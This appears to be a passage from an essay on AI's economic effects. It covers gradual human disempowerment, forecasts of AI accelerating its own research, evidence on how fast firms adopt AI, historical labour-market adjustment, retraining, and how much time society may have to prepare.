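These parts of society can keep one another in check. If companies treat people badly, for instance, voters can have the government regulate them. But *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the same connections can also spread harm. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking, and companies that profited from replacing workers could use theirs to influence laws that protected jobs.

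Attempts to help could also shift the problem from employers to the state. If the state paid everyone an income from taxes on AI companies, people would depend on it more than ever, just when it depended on them least. A worker who quarrels with her employer can look for another job, but someone who lives on a state payment can't move to another country nearly as easily.

The paper describes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but have less and less say in what happens. The paper compares these people to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or basic freedoms, because AI companies outbid them for resources or because the state comes to see them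 as a nuisance. The milder outcome would be hard to notice because incomes would be rising and crime might be falling. By the time anything went badly wrong, people might no longer be able to correct it.

The argument is convincing about how one loss could lead to another, but it doesn't show that it would. The same connections could work in people's favour, since voters who had lost their jobs would have a strong motive to tax AI companies and would outnumber the companies' owners. Much would depend on whether voters did this while the state still needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats that as far from certain, because companies and governments would have reasons to automate at every step, and each step would look harmless by itself.

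### Could people keep power without being needed?

Many people already have power without working. Pensioners produce little that a government can tax, yet politicians in most rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. So a group does not need to be productive to protect itself, as long as elections decide who governs.

But pensioners have allies whose work the state needs. Soldiers, tax officials and nurses have elderly parents and expect to grow old, and they would not willingly help a government abolish pensions. If human work became obsolete, nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position, and those allies would have lost their leverage. The comparison is most reassuring about the early stages, when the state still depends on the people who have jobs. We can learn little from it about what would keep elections honest afterwards.

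A related reply is that the right to vote doesn't depend on productivity. This is true in law, and the end of conscription suggests that it can be true in practice. But somebody has to enforce the right, and if the security forces were automated, enforcement would depend on who controlled them. If a president lost an election and refused to leave, judges would have to rule against him and police or soldiers would have to act on the ruling. Human officials, or machines built to put the law above the president's orders, could keep the vote meaningful long after people had stopped working. If the security forces were machines that obeyed the president alone, the result would count only if he chose to accept it.

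Property might also protect people. Shareholders receive dividends whether or not they work, and the owners of AI companies also benefit from secure property rights, since a government that could confiscate a pensioner's shares could also confiscate theirs. But many households own little that would pay them an income.

Owning property also protects people's comfort better than their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, though many of them went on living very well. Their example suggests that property could keep people from going hungry without preventing them from losing power relative to others.

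Finally, obedient AI could represent people as well as replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself suggests AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests and keep pace with other AI systems. A citizen's delegate could read a 1,000-page bill overnight and tell her which clause would cost her money. A company director could use one AI system to check what another had told her, which would give her back some of the time and information she needs to be more than a figurehead. Fisher hopes legislatures and courts could oversee an automated government in a similar way.

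These delegates would help most where people had lost power because they could not keep up, and less where people had lost their leverage. A trade union's negotiator gets results partly because she argues well, but mainly because the members can strike. A delegate for people whose work nobody wanted could not threaten a strike, so it could rely only on their votes, their property and the other side's goodwill. The other side would also have delegates, and could probably afford better ones.

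## How fast could AI go from assisting people to outperforming them?

People would keep most of their leverage during the transition, the period between AI that assists skilled workers and AI that outperforms them at nearly all work. Forecasts of when the transition will end range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century. The main reason to expect a short transition is that AI can do some of the research that improves AI.

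### AI that helps to build AI

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. People often imagine that humans will do all the research at a steady pace until they build such a machine, which will then take over the research and suddenly make progress far faster.

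Cotra argues in a 2023 Planned Obsolescence post that this picture is too all-or-nothing. AI researchers were already giving small jobs to GPT-4, such as writing code and finding bugs. One put off all coding for six hours when ChatGPT stopped working. This help makes the next model slightly easier to build. That model can do harder jobs, so researchers hand over more of their work, and the model after that arrives sooner still. If nothing interrupts the process, AI eventually does all the research, but by then progress has been speeding up for years.

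AI progress can be both steady and fast. Suppose people alone need 18 months to build a new generation of AI, and each generation lets them build the next one 1.5 times as quickly. The first three generations take 18, 12 and 8 months, or just over three years. The next three take less than a year between them. No generation is a bigger improvement than the one before, but somebody who planned around the early pace would have far less time than they expected. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but dangerously steep.

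### How many AI researchers could a company run?

Tom Davidson's 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, gives another reason to expect a fast transition. Davidson, then Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one has enough chips to run it on a huge number of tasks at once.

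By one estimate, OpenAI used about $3\times10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4. If training took four months, which is about ten million seconds, OpenAI's chips were doing $3\times10^{18}$ operations a second. A model of that size needs about $10^{12}$ operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. The same chips could therefore produce three million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each.

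Davidson then assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and ten times as much training data. Training would then take 100 times as much computation, but running the model would take only ten times as much per token. A company with enough chips to train the new model in four months could therefore run it on ten times as many tasks.

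| Model | Operations to train | Operations per token | Tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $3\times10^{25}$ | $10^{12}$ | 300,000 |
| GPT-5, as assumed | $3\times10^{27}$ | $10^{13}$ | 3 million |
| GPT-6, as assumed | $3\times10^{29}$ | $10^{14}$ | 30 million |

Finally, he assumed that GPT-6 would be as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, with each token equivalent to a tenth of a second of that person's thought. If OpenAI had 300 such researchers, 30 million tasks would be like having 100,000 times as many researchers.

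OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026, but it probably used less computing than the GPT-6 Davidson imagined, which would have needed 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which comes to between 250 and 600 times over four years. By Davidson's method, the number of tasks grows with the square root of training computing, so this would be enough for about five to eight million tasks rather than 30 million.

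Companies also run far fewer AI workers than their chips would allow. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. That is a thousandth of Davidson's figure. The comparison is rough, because an agent may produce far more than ten tokens a second and Anthropic has other platforms. But Anthropic also needs its chips to serve customers, train models and run experiments. Its agents still work under human supervision, so they are not yet substitutes for its researchers.

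Even with these corrections, a company with 5,000 employees and enough chips for five million tasks could run 1,000 AI workers for every person. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. But 1,000 times as many workers would not make research 1,000 times faster, because many of them would be waiting for something else.

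### From 20% of tasks to all of them

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) built an economic model of AI research to estimate how much faster progress would go. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable and could make the change within a year if they prioritised it. Automating 20% of tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, because about half of the world's $100 trillion income pays for labour.

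He measures progress in effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software quality} \times \text{computing per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a given model, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. He then estimated how quickly companies would achieve that increase.

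| How he made the estimate | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with people doing all the research | 8 years |
| Full model, with people doing all the research | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI doing more and more of the research | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with different inputs | 3 years |

The simple calculation assumes that effective compute grows about threefold a year. The full model adds bottlenecks that slow this down, then adds AI's help, which cuts the time from 12 years to five. The median is lower still, partly because the inputs depend on one another. For example, if AI that can do everything turns out to be easy to build, it can't need 10,000 times as much effective compute as weaker AI. AI research might also be easier to automate than other work.

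The three-year figure is very uncertain. A tenth of the runs took less than ten months, and another tenth took more than 12 years. Davidson's own forecast, which allowed for things he had left out of the model, had the same median but a wider range, with a 10% chance each of less than about four months and more than 20 years. He also guessed that AI would go from matching professionals at every cognitive task to greatly surpassing them in less than a year.

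Some of Davidson's inputs now look too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used to train AI grows four- to fivefold a year and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Together these would multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 a year, or 10,000-fold in about three and a half years, even if AI's help with research never increased. But companies might not be able to keep increasing their spending that quickly. Davidson also left out shortages of training data and delays in putting AI to use, and his milestones describe what AI could do rather than what businesses have adopted.

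His later work is about what would happen once AI could do AI research. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), he and Thomas Houlden considered improvements in software alone. They gave a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A 2026 paper he wrote with Houlden and the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek adds the wider economy. If better AI brings in more money, companies can buy more chips, which help to improve AI further.

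### What could slow it down

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on training the models it released. If a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month, and AI raises the number of promising ideas from 200 to 20,000, the company can still test only 100 of them a month. It might choose better ideas or find ways to test them on smaller models, but progress would not become 100 times faster. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but the results so far are inconclusive.

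Choosing well among ideas takes judgement, and the evidence about AI's judgement is mixed. According to The Decoder, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. When METR let six AI models try to improve the result further, with a budget of up to $10,000, they made only small contributions. But when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the staff 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

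*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it soon runs out of apples, and leaving it in the orchard longer won't help. A taller robot could reach more. AI research could therefore advance in spurts, with a burst of easy improvements after each new model and much slower progress until the next.

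Work that people still do also limits the overall speed. If writing code takes 80% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 3.6 times faster, because the other 20% takes as long as before. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project could go no more than five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It already applies at Anthropic, where review has become the bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

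Chip production will be harder to speed up than software development, since somebody has to build the factories and the machines inside them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra guesses that if AI outperformed the best experts at all remote work, it could become self-sufficient within a year or two, using human labour to build the first robots. She is very unsure how hard this would be.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

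The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR can measure with its current tasks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, 2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If 16 hours doubled every four months, it would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in 28 months, around the middle of 2028. If it doubled every seven months, the rate METR's original 2025 study found, this would take until 2030.

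A time horizon of a working year would not mean that AI could replace an employee for a year, because the model would fail half the time on tasks that long, and METR's tasks, like those in GDPval, are tidier than real jobs. Time horizons also measure what AI can do rather than how much it speeds up research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies publish more direct evidence, such as how much of their research spending goes on capital rather than labour.

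Anthropic has begun to publish an R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely by itself. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 in 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and reached at least AL3, where it works closely with people, in more than 90%. It did not reach AL5 in any area. The index is a prototype based on records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work. The index also measures Claude's share of the work rather than the results, and progress would hardly speed up if the tasks Claude led contributed little.

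Anthropic invited METR to spend 11 weeks studying its internal data and interviewing staff, and METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it.

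Anthropic's own earlier estimates were lower, at least 1.5 times in September and about 1.7 times in another document, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Anyone looking only at the public models could argue that the pace had not changed except for one large jump with Mythos.

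Staff using the most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, individual productivity rose twelvefold while the pace of progress less than doubled, as one would expect if experiments, computing and human review were holding the work back. They may also have been wrong, since experienced programmers in a 2025 METR trial took longer when they used AI but believed it was making them faster.

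METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed much of the analysis before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped others go faster. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. The results cover only one company over one year, which is a short time to measure a trend.

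### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without starting an intelligence explosion. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, better AI makes research more productive, but each further improvement takes more research because the easiest discoveries come first. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, progress slows down even when AI does all the work. In that case, Good was wrong to think that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

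Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. It requires

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

The return to research, $r$, is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so $r$ is about 1. The number $c$ measures how much a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rises as algorithms improve. It is about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The number $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. The acceleration sustains itself if $e$ is greater than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%.

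Nobody has measured $e$ directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave programmers no clear benefit in early 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is well below 15%. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and research needs more than their labour.

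The newer survey could raise or lower the estimate. Anthropic's staff reported twice as large a gain from the latest internal model as from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the two models are five points apart, the reported gain grew by about 15% per point, and by less if they are further apart. The gap is unknown, and knowing it would not settle the question, because the survey has the same weaknesses as the earlier one.

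Part of the recent acceleration may also come from a change that companies can't repeat. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. If the share of computing rose from 0.2% to 20%, for example, it could grow at most another fivefold before reaching 100%. After that, AI research would speed up only as the models improved or the company bought more chips.

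Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called their calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Progress can also speed up a great deal without companies automating research completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an extreme explosion in AI progress may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

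### Why forecasters disagree by decades

The AI Futures Project published the best-known fast forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In this scenario, AI outperforms the best human programmers in early 2027, takes over AI research within months, and far surpasses people at everything by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project has since changed its dates several times. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Cotra expects AI to beat the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s.

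The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, economists and people with a record of accurate forecasts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median expert expected AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, if this happened before 2100 at all.

Cotra thinks people who expect slow change and people who expect fast change have seen the same benchmarks but disagree because they start from different parts of history. Those who expect slow change point out that the richest economies have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, television and computers arrived and each seemed revolutionary. Those who expect fast change look back thousands of years. Growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC and has sped up enormously since, because more people had more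 ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. They argue that AI that could do research and build more AI would restart that process, without the years it takes for children to grow up.

The fast and slow views differ on whether large amounts of AI labour can make up for whatever else is scarce. On the fast view, a million AI researchers with too few chips would design better experiments, get more out of the chips and eventually help to build more of them. On the slow view, there is always something they can't speed up, such as an experiment, a factory or a decision that needs human judgement. The difference matters a lot in Davidson's model, where his estimate falls from 12 years to five once AI can do more and more of the research.

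Recent evidence favours the fast view, though not decisively. In August 2025, METR asked experts how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 8%. Fifteen months later, METR found that progress at Anthropic was nearly twice as fast as before. That is a smaller increase on a different measure, but a threefold acceleration no longer looks very unlikely.

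The forecasts are also partly about different things. The fast ones depend on AI becoming very good at AI research, while the institute's definition covers every office job. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve much sooner at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than at work that is hard to judge. In that case, AI could take over most AI research years before it could run a law firm or manage a hospital, which would give people in other professions some warning. They would have much less warning if AI discovered how to learn a new job from as few examples as a person needs.

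## How long would society have to adapt?

Society could have several decades to adapt, or only a few years. The time available depends on how soon AI can do the work, how quickly businesses adopt it, and how long workers and institutions take to adjust. Forecasts of AI capability cover only the first of these, and in the past adoption and adjustment have usually been much slower than advances in capability.

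Automatic telephone exchanges took decades to spread across the United States, but each city usually switched overnight. Almon Strowger patented one in 1891. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, began installing them in earnest only around 1920 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. Using census records, the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that ten years after a city switched, its former operators were more likely than comparable women elsewhere to be in a lower-paid job or not working. Younger women who had never been operators found work in offices and restaurants instead, and their overall employment did not fall.

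Automatic telephone switching took 87 years to spread across the United States, but an operator could lose her job overnight and still be worse off a decade later. Workers have only until a technology reaches their own employer to adapt, which may be long before it reaches everyone else's.

### Why it could take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI's diffusion, its spread from first users through the whole economy, will be slow. In his World Bank talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. People start to use the product, and eventually organisations, laws and habits change to make the most of it. Each stage has its own delays, and slow adoption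 also holds back invention. Self-driving cars took decades to develop partly because they had to learn on real roads, where nobody would allow many of them until they were safe.

Electricity is the standard precedent. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* recounts the economic historian Paul David's finding that American factories took nearly half a century after the dynamo was invented to reorganise themselves around it. At first, many owners simply replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order the work required. But this often meant putting up a new building and retraining all the workers.

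Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that better AI would not remove delays like these, because most of their causes lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. AI also tends to speed up steps that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or something else holds up the rest. In law, extra productivity may even cancel out, because a case won't end any sooner if AI lets both sides file twice as many documents.

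On this view, even an impressive new model is hardly evidence of when most jobs will change. In 2025, its proponents predicted that the world would look much the same in 2027.

### Why AI could spread faster

AI needs much less new equipment than electricity did, at least for office work. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80% of students at one elite American college were using it within two years of ChatGPT's release. They already had laptops and phones, and the basic service was free. But students can adopt AI unusually easily, whereas a hospital has to protect patients' records, connect AI to its existing systems and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

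AI might also do much of the installation itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that electricity and computers are poor precedents for a technology that can speed up its own integration, and calls the evidence so far mixed. At present, OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor manufacturer John Deere. AI as good as those engineers could work at thousands of firms at once, reading old code, moving data and testing the new systems. Firms would still have to wait for a regulator's approval or an agreement with a trade union.

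One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how quickly a delay in adoption can disappear. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. They cite this as evidence that having access to a technology is different from using it. But use of the reasoning models rose sharply when GPT-5 automated the choice of model. Users didn't have to learn anything or reorganise their work, because OpenAI had made the decision for them.

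New firms can also adopt a technology without having to reorganise. Esposito and Zhang (2026) show in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that as computers spread, American firms that had first hired staff in 1978 or later came to account for 42% of payroll jobs by 1998, while employment at older firms fell by 5.7 million. (Both work at micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI.) The shift to new firms took 20 years, but a firm run mostly by AI might grow faster because it would hardly need to recruit. It would still have to win customers and obtain licences.

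The argument that society would have decades to adapt is strongest for medicine, education and government, where rules and public trust matter and competitors can't easily take over. It is weaker for software or marketing, where a client can change supplier within a month. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that possibility harder to dismiss than when they wrote.

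### How far adoption has got

Workers have taken up AI quickly. Esposito and Zhang compare it with earlier technologies by counting the years from the first usable product:

| Technology | Counted from | Share of employed US adults using it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1977 | 25% after 7 years, 46% after 16 |
| Internet | 1995 | 26% after 5 years, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019 (GPT-2) | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

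By this count, generative AI has spread much faster than the personal computer and about as fast as the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead counts from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and finds that AI has spread faster than both. ChatGPT is probably the fairer starting point, since hardly anyone used GPT-2 at work.

Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of businesses with employees were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10% in October 2025. The figure then jumped to 17%, mostly because the Bureau began asking about AI use in any part of the business, and it reached 24% by October 2026. If the share kept rising at the past year's pace, half of all firms would use AI by about early 2030.

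Firms have been good at predicting their own adoption of AI. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% expected to be using AI within six months, which was close to the share that later used it. These surveys could therefore give governments warning of a sudden rise in AI use, but only about six months ahead.

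Counting users also exaggerates how much work AI does. A firm counts as a user whether it drafts an occasional advertisement with AI or runs its claims department on it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer areas, such as marketing or IT. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, and AI-related job cuts had occurred in only 2% of firms. Narayanan estimated that AI was used in 0.5% to 3.5% of American working hours when about 40% of adults were using it. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, equivalent to saving a quarter of those hours.

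The number of job cuts may not stay low. The Census paper finds that firms that used AI in more parts of the business and invested more in it were more likely to have reduced employment because of it. This is a correlation, but it suggests that AI has eliminated few jobs partly because most firms have barely begun to use it.

### How long past adjustments took

In Britain, wages lagged behind output per worker for about two generations during the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%. But somebody who started work in 1790 would probably have died before wages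 began to catch up. The length of the pause is uncertain, because another historian, Gregory Clark, uses different records of wages and prices and finds earlier gains.

Workers who lose a long-held job may never regain their lost earning power. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) used official records to follow workers in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with an employer and left while it was cutting many of its staff in the early 1980s. Five or six years later, long after most had found other work, they were still earning about 25% less than expected had they kept their jobs. Part of their value had come from knowing one firm or industry, and a new employer had no reason to pay for that knowledge.

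Whole regions can take just as long. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American areas that made goods China began to export in large quantities with areas that didn't. The growth in imports levelled off around 2010, but in 2019 the exposed areas still had lower employment rates and incomes. Few people had moved away, apart from immigrants and adults under 40. In later work with other economists, they found that these places had more jobs than before the imports arrived, but largely because of people who had been too young to work at the time. These new workers mostly took fairly low-paid jobs in services such as health care and shops, and many of the former factory workers never recovered.

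As in the telephone operators' cities, people in these places adjusted mainly by younger people entering different work. That takes about a generation and depends on new workers finding jobs. AI seems to be affecting new workers first, at least in programming and customer service, so this way of adjusting might work less well than before.

New kinds of work also take time to appear. Esposito and Zhang cite research by Autor and others that tracks when new job titles entered the census. Titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of American work in 1990, and those added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000. If AI created new work at a similar rate, and people were still better at it than machines, ten years of new jobs might employ one worker in ten, but two years of new jobs would employ very few.

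### Can retraining speed this up?

Retraining is the obvious way to help people move sooner. Experts surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) strongly preferred targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Trials suggest that retraining can work, but that ordinary programmes often don't.

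The largest recent American trial tested programmes under the Workforce Investment Act by randomly assigning more than 30,000 jobseekers to different levels of help. Personal advice from employment staff raised earnings, but people also offered money for training earned no more over the next two and a half years than people who got the advice alone. The trial may understate the value of training, because many people without this money found other ways to pay for a course.

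Programmes that train people for jobs local employers are trying to fill have done much better. In several randomised trials, they raised earnings by more than a tenth, and the best raised them by about a third. They usually selected applicants for basic skills and motivation, and most participants had been in low-paid work. A 50-year-old accountant who lost a well-paid job might gain much less. The programmes would also be hard to expand if AI were taking over many occupations at once, because they depend on knowing which jobs employers will still need to fill a few years later.

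Even when retraining helps, the benefits may not last. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign trade and applied for government-funded retraining. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so he could compare similar people who did and did not get help. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but by the end their yearly advantage had disappeared, even though AI was not also learning to do their new jobs.

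### What two, ten or thirty years would allow

How quickly AI improves can matter more than how much it improves. In Esposito and Zhang's economic model, AI computing becomes 50% more efficient and new products become easier to start. If AI improves suddenly, paid working hours fall by 4.6% and real wages by 9%, and hours take about three years to recover. If the same improvement is spread over seven years, hours fall by at most about 0.2% and real wages by at most about 0.1%. This is because firms need time to find customers for the extra output. If AI cuts the work needed for each product before sales can grow, firms need fewer people in the meantime.

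The model describes a modest improvement in an economy that always has work for people, so it does not show that a gradual transition would protect wages from AI that could do nearly everything. A longer transition would still give people more time to prepare. The table below assumes that governments and workers start preparing only when the transition begins, and that businesses adopt AI as soon as it can do the work. Slower adoption would give people more time.

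| Adjustment | Time it takes | 2-year transition | 10-year transition | 30-year transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 4 years | Students graduate 2 years too late | Graduates can use it for 6 years | Graduates can use it for 26 years |
| Career | About 40 years | 5% of workers retire | 25% retire | 75% retire |
| Tax reform | 3 to 10 years | Higher or lower rates of existing taxes | A new national tax, perhaps an international one | Several rounds of reform and correction |
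| New public fund | 6 years or more before it pays out | The fund holds 4% of a year's national income | It holds 23% | It holds 95% |
| Treaty | 4 to 20 years | An informal agreement | A treaty, if the main powers want one | A treaty with inspections and later amendments |

The retirement figures assume that workers' ages are evenly spread. They measure how far an occupation could shrink if it stopped hiring but dismissed nobody. Most of the adjustment could happen this way over 30 years, but almost none of it could over two. Even over ten years, most people would be displaced in mid-career.

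The times for tax reform come from two cases. Ronald Reagan asked for a simpler American tax system in January 1984 and signed the law in October 1986. In 2013, the OECD began the project that led to the international minimum tax on large companies, which the first countries applied in 2024. Treaties vary even more. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, came into force less than four years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea came into force 21 years after negotiations began.

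Even after a law creates a public fund, the fund needs time to grow. Alaskans voted in 1976 to save some of their oil revenue, and the state paid its first dividend in 1982. The table's figures are for a fund that receives 2% of national income every year and earns a return three percentage points higher than the economy's growth rate. After two years, such a fund would be far too small to replace people's wages. A government could create a large fund immediately only by borrowing or by taking over assets that already had owners.

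Governments can act much faster in emergencies if they already have the means. In 2020 the United States began paying people about two weeks after passing a relief law, because the tax authorities already had many people's bank details. In a two-year transition, governments would have to rely almost entirely on the taxes, agencies and agreements they had at the start. Ten years would be enough to build new institutions, but most workers would still have to change careers. If the transition ended in economic obsolescence, a new career would only help for a while, and people would then depend on the new institutions permanently.

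### "We Must Act Now"

Governments would have to start preparing for a two-year transition before it began. If a fund takes six years to pay its first dividend, for example, a government would have to start it four years before the transition to have it ready by the end. This is the best argument for "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement that economists and AI researchers published on 13 July 2026.

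The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. This could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" and much faster, with big gains in living standards but also risks such as large-scale job loss. The statement calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that will "steer AI in a direction that complements humans".

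Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 people signed, including 16 Nobel laureates. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn* lists Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among them, along with senior people from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list shows that many leading economists take the possibility seriously, but signing did not require them to agree on how likely it was or what to do. The text says only that AI "may" and "could" have these effects.

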